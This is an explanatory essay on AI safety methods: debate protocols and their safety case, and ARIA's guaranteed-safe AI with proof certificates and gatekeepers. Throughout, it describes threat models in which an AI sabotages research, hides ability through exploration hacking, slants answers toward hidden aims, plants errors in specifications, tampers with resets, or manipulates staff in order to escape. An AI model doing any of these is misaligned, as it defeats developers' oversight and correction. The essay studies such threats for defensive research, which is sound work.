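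Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these results have limits. A person with enough time must be able to check the whole written argument step by step, and the debaters have to predict people's opinions very accurately. The proofs also treat those opinions as the standard of truth, though real judges are often wrong. And they don't solve obfuscated arguments, which have been a problem for debate since 2020.

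*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) says that debate's assumption of two equally able models, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic, and it develops checks that need only one model. Equal ability seems the smaller problem, because the two debaters can be copies of the same model, and in doubly-efficient debate the honest side can win with less computation than its opponent. Truthfulness is a bigger problem, because no theorem about the game can show that a real training run will produce an honest player. Debate's supporters need a separate argument for that, and their most detailed attempt is the 2025 safety case sketch.

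### A safety case for an AI researcher

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI to help with its own AI research. Each task would have taken a person 5 to 15 working days in 2025, and none is a question about values. One copy of the system advises staff but can't run code. Another, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, uses the machines freely for about 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The sketch aims to rule out sabotage by the agent. It doesn't cover the adviser, which could do harm by manipulating staff and would need a separate argument.

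The argument has four main claims:

1. *Skill*: training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. *Honesty*: at that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. *Persistence*: the share of wrong answers stays low once the company puts the system to work.
4. *Tolerance*: that share of errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In the sketch, an answer counts as honest only if it is correct. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, in which a person can be honest but wrong.

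To establish **skill**, the company would first need a mathematical proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play well. It would then need signs that training had finished, such as scores that have stopped rising. But scores also stop rising if the debaters are stuck in mediocre habits or are holding back, for example through *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well so that training cannot reinforce it. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob to win. If Alice's results barely worsen, that is some evidence that Alice was already playing as well as possible. Another idea is to use singular learning theory to search the model's internal structure for signs of untapped ability.

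In May 2025 none of these methods was reliable. Buhl and colleagues called this a major gap, and their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching best play was "mostly a hunch". In the comments on the forum version of their sketch, one critic argued that closing this gap would mean solving most of the original problem. An AI might know a secret password that trial and error in training would never bring out, and a method that guaranteed the AI would reveal even that password would come close to solving alignment. This is a serious objection to any claim that covers the worst case, but a weaker one for a slightly superhuman system on ordinary research tasks, where the company only has to show that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. The critic also thought that partial solutions for some levels of ability looked quite feasible.

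The **honesty** claim is hard to support because people can't check most of the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate every branch. If each statement had ten possible replies and debates ran to ten statements, there would be ten billion branches. Nobody could run this process, but it is definite enough for the company to reason about. The company would have to show that debate gives almost the same answers as the exhaustive process, and that the exhaustive process's answers are mostly true.

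A proof could establish that the answers match, if the rules of the debate keep obfuscated arguments from winning. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate would do this, but it requires the extra assumption that small changes in the intermediate probabilities don't overturn the final answer. They had no evidence yet that real research questions meet this condition. When a question doesn't, the protocol returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but not more dangerous.

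Evidence that the exhaustive process finds the truth will probably always be less firm. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but their shared biases will remain. In mathematics, researchers can hold trial debates and compare the verdicts with known answers. In most other fields, they can only test judges for biases that psychologists have already described. Some true conclusions are hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that an experiment isn't worth running. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who saw only the ends of the branches would miss it. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most debates, and the company would need to know that this model wasn't misjudging on purpose.

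Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to get. One commenter worried that debates would ask judges questions unlike any they had considered before, above all in philosophy, where people are slow and easily misled. Irving replied that a protocol could be built to report uncertainty when a question is too unlike those people judge well, and compared this to Newtonian physics. Physicists could see where Newton's theory began to fail long before they had a better one, and it remained useful elsewhere. The reply works only if people can safely leave the hardest questions unanswered for a while, and Irving granted that this might not be possible in a contest between rival AI systems.

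**Persistence** matters because a system may behave differently once it is at work. It may meet unfamiliar tasks, or it may have been faking good behaviour in training. Under the sketch, training therefore never stops. Debates continue to test every answer the adviser gives and every action the agent takes, and the company regularly retrains the system on the results. This gives up one attraction of the original proposal, in which the debates could stop once training was over. The evidence for persistence is mostly about engineering, because the company has to show that it retrains often enough and updates every copy.

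### Why the stakes must be low

The last claim, **tolerance**, determines where anyone could use the method. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, or about 10. If each error wastes an hour of computing, the company loses 10 hours and may not notice. But if a single error could let the agent escape, the same system is useless. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even with an error rate a hundred times lower, about one run in ten would contain at least one error. The company might do two runs a day, in which case it would have a run with an error about every five days.

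The sketch states the condition with two quantities. One is ρ, the most that any single decision can cost, and the other is k, the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next. The stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything the company could lose. Over T decisions, with an error rate of ε, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most about

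ρk√T + ρεT,

leaving aside constant factors. The first part is the cost of adapting to new conditions. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so on average it fades. The second part comes from the errors that debate fails to remove, and it never fades. In the example it is ρ × 0.01 × 1,000, or 10ρ, and another 1,000 decisions would add 10ρ more. The company can reduce it only by lowering the error rate or by making sure that each decision matters less.

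The argument so far covers only accidental errors. UK AISI points out that the worst case is an advanced system that chooses where to fail, and ten well-chosen errors can do far more damage than ten random ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They try to arrange the work so that successful sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run. For example, if the agent could get away with only about 10 bad actions, the research would be safe if sabotage took 50 but not if it took 5.

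Several parts of the set-up raise that number. The datacentre is offline, and the resets are meant to stop errors from compounding across runs. A separately trained version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. To show that this is enough, the company would need experts to work through the possible attacks and outside inspectors to confirm that staff followed the procedure. The sketch covers sabotage, but someone would still have to write similar arguments for two other threats, hidden malware and escape from the datacentre.

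Buhl and colleagues list ways the claim could fail. Continued training might make the agent capable enough to do serious damage in fewer steps. The agent might interfere with the resets, or mislead people over many months with statements that are each true but slanted. In the forum discussion, one of the four co-authors agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The co-author also agreed that the sketch had said too little about the risk that the company would not keep to the set-up, perhaps because the AI had talked someone out of it.

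The stakes will probably not be low for the most dangerous systems, so this safety case cannot cover them. It is intended for a more modest use, in which an early, carefully confined system does alignment research that could help make later, more powerful systems safe. The safety case also proposes using debate to filter an agent's possible actions before the agent takes any of them, which would reduce errors but couldn't rule them out.

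### Why AISI invested in debate

AISI also studies *control*, which means monitoring and restricting an AI that may be working against its developers. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that control stops being reliable once an AI is so capable that its work is too hard for human auditors to follow. More capable systems therefore have to be aligned. AISI's Alignment Team began with honesty because many of the ways an AI could do great harm depend on deceiving people. An honest system could also tell people whether a plan was dangerous, or do research on other safety problems without sabotaging it.

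The choice of debate reflects a judgement that stronger guarantees may be out of reach. Debate offers a guarantee about the end point of training, which Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, placed between testing alone and a full proof that a model obeys its specification on any input. Pfau considered the full proof the best outcome but wrote that it "seems hard", and UK AISI likewise thought that full formal verification might be too hard. Both judgements may be too pessimistic about proof, because they date from spring 2025, about half a year before ARIA concluded that ordinary commercial AI would soon acquire most of the abilities ARIA's programme needed.

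Even if proofs became easier to produce, debate would keep its clearest advantage, its ability to deal with informal questions. Nobody has a formal specification of what makes a study clearly flawed or a research direction promising. A proof checker can't address such questions until someone writes that specification, whereas a debate can put the disputed step to a person. Relying on people's judgement also introduces their errors, but formal methods can help with this. In the forum discussion, Irving noted that ordinary software could handle the parts of an argument that people can formalise, which would leave fewer questions for human judges.

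Debate also fits the way developers already build AI systems. They would start with an ordinary language model and train it further by rewarding whichever copy wins a debate, without changing its internal design. Systems that learn by playing against themselves had reached superhuman strength at Go and chess before 2018, partly because each player's opponent improves along with it. Developers also already train models to predict human preferences, so that people don't have to judge every answer. Debate is therefore easier to adopt than a method that needs a new kind of AI. However, Irving and colleagues conceded that debaters might be weaker than systems not trained to debate, which would give developers less reason to use them.

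AISI's other reason was that a safety case sketch could spread the work. A company that wants to make the argument has to support every claim in it, so each claim without evidence is a research problem, and many of these problems make sense to people who have never worked on AI safety. Some examples from AISI's lists are:

| Gap in the argument | Question for researchers | Who might answer it |
|---|---|---|
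| Debaters may hold arguments back | When does the end of training mean that no better strategy remains? | Learning theorists |
| Small changes may overturn an answer | Can an unstable argument be rebuilt as a stable one? | Complexity theorists |
| Judges share blind spots | Can the rules detect that a verdict hangs on a few unreliable judgements? | Complexity theorists, cognitive scientists |
| An answer may be correct but serve a hidden aim | How can an AI choose among good answers without favouring its own ends? | Game theorists |
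| Debaters may have aims of their own | How much will they reveal, and under which rules? | Economists |

UK AISI thought the problems it already knew of, most of which don't depend on one another, were enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. The Alignment Project later funded work on many of them. Pfau said in his talk that another method of scalable oversight could replace debate in the sketch and leave much the same problems to solve. One reader who did not expect debate to work welcomed AISI's agenda because of this overlap. The overlap makes the investment safer, since much of the research would still be useful if debate failed. It also makes the problems' usefulness only weak evidence for debate itself, because a sketch that started from a different method might have led to many of them too.

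Engineers in other fields might not recognise the result as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including the work of Buhl and colleagues, for borrowing the term from safety-critical industries without adopting enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life and use it from the start to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to use it to justify a system that already exists. The criticism matters less for AISI's list of open problems than for a company that hopes to satisfy a regulator. Such a company would have to start analysing hazards well before the debaters had finished training.

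## The case for guaranteed-safe AI

A safety case built on debate works only where a few errors are tolerable. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to cover settings where one error may be too many, such as an electricity grid or a self-driving car, and they model their approach on older kinds of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Engineers can now calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it, and supporters want the developers of powerful AI to do something similar.

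Testing alone gives a weaker kind of assurance. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. The figure may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. Tests are also weak evidence about an AI that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA's programme therefore asks for a statement of this form:

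For every set of starting conditions C in a family I, the chance of an unsafe outcome is at most p%.

The family can be infinite, so no series of tests could cover it, but a proof can.

### Degrees of rigour

A proof of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the ways of building each by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
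|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, with checks against models that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | Random variations on a test template |
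| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
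| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same, but starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The numbers cannot be compared across columns, and one system can mix levels. For example, engineers might model a car's sensors very rigorously and the people around it much less rigorously.

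Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A later version of Dalrymple's plan also accepted level 7, where the estimate would eventually become correct but nobody can tell how far off it is now. This gave ARIA more methods to explore, but a level 7 result is much weaker than what most people would understand by "guaranteed".

A **world model** only has to cover what matters for the specification. People have already written such models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics. For more complex environments, supporters expect AI systems to draft models as readable programs that experts can audit.

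The model should also record what its makers don't know. They may know how likely a transformer is to fail but not how likely a particular pedestrian is to step off the kerb. The model can instead list everything the pedestrian might plausibly do, without probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe in every case. This probably makes the car more cautious, because it has to allow for behaviour that most pedestrians never show.

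Critics doubt that people can model the world well enough to guarantee an AI's safety. Supporters reply that the main alternative, understanding the AI itself, may be harder. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, and a model of an AI's surroundings may likewise be simpler than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the easier approach will vary from field to field, and that only experience can show which it is.

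A **safety specification** can compare what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it. Dalrymple's original plan gives an example with a limit of 1 in 10,000, which in words is:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The test compares two hypothetical runs of the world model with the same weather, equipment faults and luck. The AI acts in the first run and does nothing in the second, and harm counts only if it occurs in the first but not the second. The death of a patient who would have died anyway therefore doesn't count against a hospital's AI. An AI that never did anything would pass easily, so developers need separate requirements for usefulness. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a choice about acceptable risk, which supporters think the public should ideally help to make.

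Developers often train AI systems to maximise a score, where higher is always better, but a system can satisfy a safety specification completely. Once it has done so, it gains nothing by optimising further, which reduces the pressure to exploit loopholes in the specification's wording.

Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has formally defined what it means for a camera to recognise a cyclist correctly, since the definition would have to cover every cyclist in every kind of light. A collision is much easier to define, so engineers can require the whole car to avoid collisions without first defining what a cyclist looks like.

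### Why the AI can stay untrusted

If an untrusted AI submits a false proof, the verifier rejects it. If the AI holds back a proof it could have found, people lose a useful output but are no less safe. Debate is more vulnerable to an AI that holds back, because the safety case for debate requires both debaters to have tried their best arguments in training.

AI systems can now write more proofs than any human reviewer could read. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, an average of nearly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than five years to read all 180 million lines. The length of the proofs matters much less if a small program that people trust can check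 them.

Proofs can also improve the training of AI systems. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Dalrymple told ARIA that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder to game, because a proof has to cover every case.

A proof still leaves the AI some freedom. If ten outputs all come with valid certificates, a dishonest AI can choose the one that suits its own aims, unless the specification rules that one out. An AI that helps write the world model or the specification could also plant an error that would carry into every later proof. Dalrymple's plan would limit such AIs to roughly human ability and have people review each change they proposed, much as programmers review changes to shared code. The AI that searches for proofs needs less oversight. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science and connecting it only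 to a theorem prover, so that it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it.

### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a town keeps a large battery for emergencies. If the battery runs flat, the hospital loses power, so "flat" is the unsafe state. In the engineers' world model, the charge each hour either rises by one unit, with probability 2/3, or falls by one unit, with probability 1/3. The battery starts with 10 units and, for the moment, has no maximum. The engineers want to limit the chance that it *ever* runs flat. Simulations can't settle this, because every simulation has to stop.

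The certificate is a function B that assigns a danger score to each level of charge. The checker has to confirm three things:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of B an hour later is no higher than its value now.

If all three are true, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. If B starts at 0.001, that chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

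For the battery, B(n) = (1/2)ⁿ works, where n is the number of units left. It is never negative, and at zero charge it equals 1. The third check takes one line:

2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)ⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ

The average stays the same, so it never rises. With 10 units, B starts at 1/1,024, and the chance that the battery ever runs flat is just under 1 in 1,000.

An example with 1,024 identical towns, each starting with 10 units, shows why the rule works. Their danger scores initially add up to 1, and on average the total can't rise. Each town whose battery runs flat adds 1 to the total from then on, and no town's score can go below zero to offset it. So on average, at most one town ever loses power. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*, and the rule that turns it into a limit on risk is Ville's inequality. *Robust Safety under Stochastic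 Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) used the same inequality to limit the chance that a controlled system leaves its safe region.

The threshold can also be a number other than 1. If B starts at no more than δ and is at least Λ in every unsafe state, the limit is δ/Λ. This form appears in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025).

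The hard part was thinking of (1/2)ⁿ. For a power grid with thousands of changing quantities, nobody is likely to guess a suitable formula. In the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann describes training a neural network to serve as the certificate instead. Checking such a network takes much more than one line of algebra, but still far less work than finding it.

Real batteries also have a maximum charge. Suppose this one holds 20 units. When it is full, the charge can fall but not rise, so at that one level the average of B goes up by about 0.0000003 an hour. The third check now fails, as it should, because a battery of limited size will eventually meet a run of bad hours long enough to drain it. The engineers can still get a guarantee for a limited period. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the limit as

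γ + cT,

where γ is the starting value of B, c is the most that its average can rise in one step, and T is the number of steps. For the town's battery, this is just under 1 in 1,000 over three days and about 1 in 270 over a year.

If the engineers forgot to include the battery's maximum in the model, the first certificate would still pass all three checks, because the checks test it only against that model.

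### One output through the gatekeeper

Suppose the town now lets an AI use the same battery to trade electricity, and nobody knows whether the AI has any goal besides profit. Under the safety specification, the chance of a flat battery must stay below 1 in 1,000.

The town could ask for a proof, before the AI starts work, that it will always obey. For a large neural network, that may be out of reach. A gatekeeper can instead check each action just before it takes effect. For this, the town also needs a *backup controller*, a much simpler program that stops all trading and recharges the battery. Suppose the odds in the engineers' model describe the battery under the backup's control, and the backup can stay in charge for up to three days. The gatekeeper then allows a sale only if the backup could take over afterwards and still meet the limit, which means leaving at least 10 units. An evening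 might go like this:

| Time | Units in battery | The AI proposes to sell | Units left | Risk if the backup then took over | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | 15 | 4 | 11 | About 1 in 2,000 | Allows the sale |
| 7 pm | 12 | 2 | 10 | Just under 1 in 1,000 | Allows the sale |
| 8 pm | 11 | 3 | 8 | About 1 in 250 | Refuses; the backup takes over |

The refusal at 8 pm is safe because the 7 pm check had already shown that the backup could cope from there. Each allowed action leaves the battery in a state the backup can handle, so there is always a safe fallback at the next step. Dalrymple's original plan applies the same rule if the check runs out of time. The method works whatever the AI's reasons for wanting to sell, even if the AI is far more capable than the people who wrote the rules.

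The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to each handover to the backup. If the town kept giving control back to the AI and the backup had to step in 100 times a year, the yearly risk could be close to 10%. The town would then need to set a stricter limit for each handover or wait until the battery was nearly full before letting the AI trade again.

A run-time monitor guards against a different risk, that the world model is wrong. In the model, the charge falls in one hour out of three when nobody is trading. If it fell in eight out of ten such hours, the monitor should hand control to the backup, because a stretch that bad would occur only about one time in 300 if the model were right.

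But the backup's certificate relies on the same odds, so it may no longer be valid just when the town needs the backup. Supporters therefore want the backup to rest on weaker assumptions than the main system. It might be able to protect the hospital even in an unusually bad week by disconnecting less important customers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. The main system follows a full set of driving rules in the conditions that engineers have modelled. In other conditions, the backup keeps to a smaller set of core safety rules, because switching off the controller in a moving car would be dangerous.

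The town can also limit how long the AI runs before it has to pass another check or move to a safe mode. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Shorter periods are also easier to verify.

### The original plan: a consensus on gatekeepers

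A certificate can convince someone who distrusts the person presenting it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, some of which countries could ratify largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. Rival AI developers might similarly check each other's systems. They might not have to reveal the systems, because a *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a claim is true without disclosing the evidence, although such proofs still take a lot of computing. Regulators and the public could also read the specification and dispute the assumptions behind it, which they can't easily do with a company's private tests.

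Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA relied on this possibility. It aimed to refute three common doubts, one with each area of the programme:

- The tooling area would answer the doubt that anyone can formally specify what safety means in the real world.
- The machine-learning area would answer the doubt that an AI which provably meets such a specification can compete with other AI systems.
- The applications area would answer the doubt that anyone would use it.

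By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted a working demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds. It intended such demonstrations to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA also hoped to show that AI deployed this way would be far less risky than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot.

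The plan used a simplified game theory model to explain how a demonstration could change what countries and companies do. Each player decides whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until the world has good enough defences against rogue AI. The decision depends on how many years this would take and how much of the profit from unconstrained AI the players could earn in the meantime. The plan estimated that the prevailing view in 2024 was 30 years and 3% of the profit, which would leave no player wanting to commit. After a successful programme, people might expect 13 years and 6%, and committing would make sense for each player as long as the others did too. The plan supposed that the true figures might be better still, at 10 years and 20%.

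These numbers were illustrative assumptions, and demonstrations in a few narrow fields would have had to persuade a lot of people. But the model helps explain why ARIA cared so much about commercial value, since few players would wait for guaranteed-safe systems that earned almost nothing along the way.

Dalrymple also thought success could be dangerous, because a method for making AI systems reliably meet any specification would work for harmful ones too. The plan was therefore to keep the machine-learning work in a secure organisation, whose board would decide what to publish, and to make the tooling open to everyone.

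### The 2026 plan: tools for fleets of AI agents

By May 2026, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and an early international consensus on gatekeepers looked less likely. Ammann's revised plan centres on an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model systems, write software and prove properties of both.

The *theory* part is about what people and AI agents can express. Engineers have specialised languages for physical processes, random events and computer programs, but a power station involves all of these at once. ARIA's theorists want a common foundation that lets these languages work together, so that engineers could join a model of a generator to a model of the software that controls it. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases.

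The *infrastructure* part stores the results in a database. Existing proof software suits people who work on one file at a time, but ARIA wants thousands of agents to explore different proofs in parallel, each with its own copy, and to merge what they find. The database would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. If two agents' changes conflicted, it would identify the broken requirement, whereas ordinary tools only show which lines of text differ. It would also keep failed attempts so that other agents could learn from them.

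The *human-interaction* part should help people examine the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. Its tools might show a reviewer an odd case that a specification allows, or an assumption that nobody had written down. ARIA wants a small team to be able to direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents.

The *social* part deals with questions that can't be settled by proof, such as who decides what level of risk is acceptable and how to combine the views of people who disagree. It also covers what happens when a proof passes from one organisation to another. A hospital that buys verified software needs good evidence that the proof applies to the version it installed, and the supplier may want to provide that evidence without revealing its code.

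Cybersecurity is the first application. A US defence research programme called HACMS had already shown that verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. The work of proving software correct has usually grown quickly with the size of the system, but ARIA expects AI to change that. In November 2025, Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where links that once ran along dedicated wires now use the internet.

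From there, Ammann wants to extend the methods to more kinds of system, including hardware, software that runs many processes at once, and machinery in an uncertain environment. Another aim is to move from small examples to software that people use every day and keep changing. The programme ends in late 2027, so it will probably achieve only some of this. Ammann expects the most important applications to come afterwards, from other people who use the toolkit.

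### From containing AI to withstanding it

ARIA's main aim has shifted from containing powerful AI to making critical systems resilient. Under its 2024 plan, a dangerous AI would sit behind a gatekeeper. The 2026 plan allows for a dangerous AI running without one, and aims to make sure that the systems such an AI attacks don't have the flaws it needs. ARIA already hoped in 2024 that guaranteed-safe AI would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AI, but resilience is now its immediate goal.

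The new aim is easier to pursue a piece at a time. A water company can install verified software without waiting for an international agreement, and each installation is useful even if nobody else follows. But verified software doesn't restrain the AI itself. An attacker who can't break into the company's network could still persuade an employee to hand over a password, which a proof about the network software would not prevent.

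Much of the technical method has stayed the same. ARIA still wants world models, specifications that people have audited, and certificates that a small trusted program can check. For machinery and other physical systems, Ammann keeps the main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. Some later applications may only give advice, such as a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees that a person can check before acting.

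The AI agents also remain untrusted, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. A checker can reject a bad proof from a deceptive agent, but it can't make the agent produce a good one or suggest the right specification. ARIA therefore still monitors whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and reviews whether to assume that people will still be able to steer the most advanced models through 2030.

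## Whether honest debaters win in practice

An honest AI that knows its opponent is wrong can still lose a debate if it can't find the mistake and show it to the judge. Some of the earliest tests of whether honest debaters could do this used people instead of AI systems. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran debates about physics puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. According to *Writeup*, an early account of the project, one debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. Judges had at most ten minutes to read and decide, and the researchers wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time.

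The researchers repeatedly changed the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. Some debaters dodged questions, so new rules made both sides state separate claims and argue about one at a time. Others made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. The rules for AI debaters therefore let an opponent question a saved copy of the speaker, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The scoring also favoured overconfident debaters. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 98% is more accurate than one who says 99.99%, but the second will look better 98 times in 100. The revised rules reward accurate probabilities.

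### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2020 the researchers found a trick they couldn't fix, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument for almost any answer. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds the argument almost certainly contains false statements, but neither debater knows which they are. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater replies that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

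Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater can examine 10 at random. The honest debater will miss the flaw and lose in 99 debates out of 100, so training rewards the liar. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the honest debater would have to examine 500 steps, and the debate would then save little work.

The judge can't do much better. A judge who starts out 50% confident in the argument, then checks ten steps and finds them all correct, should be only 50.25% confident, because a false argument of this kind would also pass the test 99 times in 100.

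Banning long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped some honest arguments about the physics puzzles and had about 30 statements in each before they were half finished. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favour the honest side, which was probably unrealistic.

Prime numbers provide a simpler example. A quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits has factors without revealing what they are. A liar who says that it has none can divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which one could require factoring the number, and that may be beyond any computer. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, since the honest side could explain that factors are hard to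 find. They saw no similar way to expose the trick in the physics debates.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is trustworthy only when randomly checking an argument's steps would probably reveal a flaw if there were one. This is true of arguments that are short or that would take many mistakes to overturn. For example, if 100 of 1,000 steps are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one false step about 65% of the time. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

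### Letting the honest side be unsure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the honest side an easier job. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his figure agrees with her answer.
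2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A simple calculation shows what these new figures imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's first figure in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
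5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's next set of figures.

Later rounds carry larger rewards, so if Bob lies early and an honest Alice catches him near the end, she wins back more than she lost.

The false argument with 1,000 steps shows why this helps. Suppose Alice splits it into ten parts, then splits one of those into ten, and then does so again. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is, so he gives the conclusion a probability of zero and spreads his doubt evenly:

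| Round | Steps in each of the ten subclaims | Bob's probability that a subclaim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 10 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.9% |

Bob's figures are consistent at every level. Ten parts with a 1% chance each of containing the flaw add up to a 10% chance for the whole, which is what he said a round earlier. Alice's only chance to win is in the last round. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She would have to know where the flaw is to do better, so Bob defeats the argument without finding its mistake.

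Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can use the same figures against an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true. Bob is now badly wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so Alice earns almost nothing for exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their promise to *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes of this kind. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

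P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

An argument is sturdier when ρ is smaller. Suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies found that a drug works, and 60 of them did. The claim fails only if at least 15 of those 60, or one in four, are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. For a chain of 1,000 steps in which any single error is fatal, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion unreliable.

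### What the theorem leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice comes out ahead against any Bob, however powerful, if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her rewards low on average while using not much more computation than she does. The second result doesn't require a stable argument, so unstable arguments make the method less useful but not less safe.

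Together these results imply that a fully trained Alice answers nearly every question correctly if, on almost all questions, the argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. For a debate of depth three with ρ at 4, the theorem guarantees at most 5% wrong answers only if each of these conditions fails on no more than about 1 question in 25,600. Nobody knows how close real research questions come to meeting that standard. Developers would at least be able to tell if training had failed, because Alice's average reward would stay below a known level.

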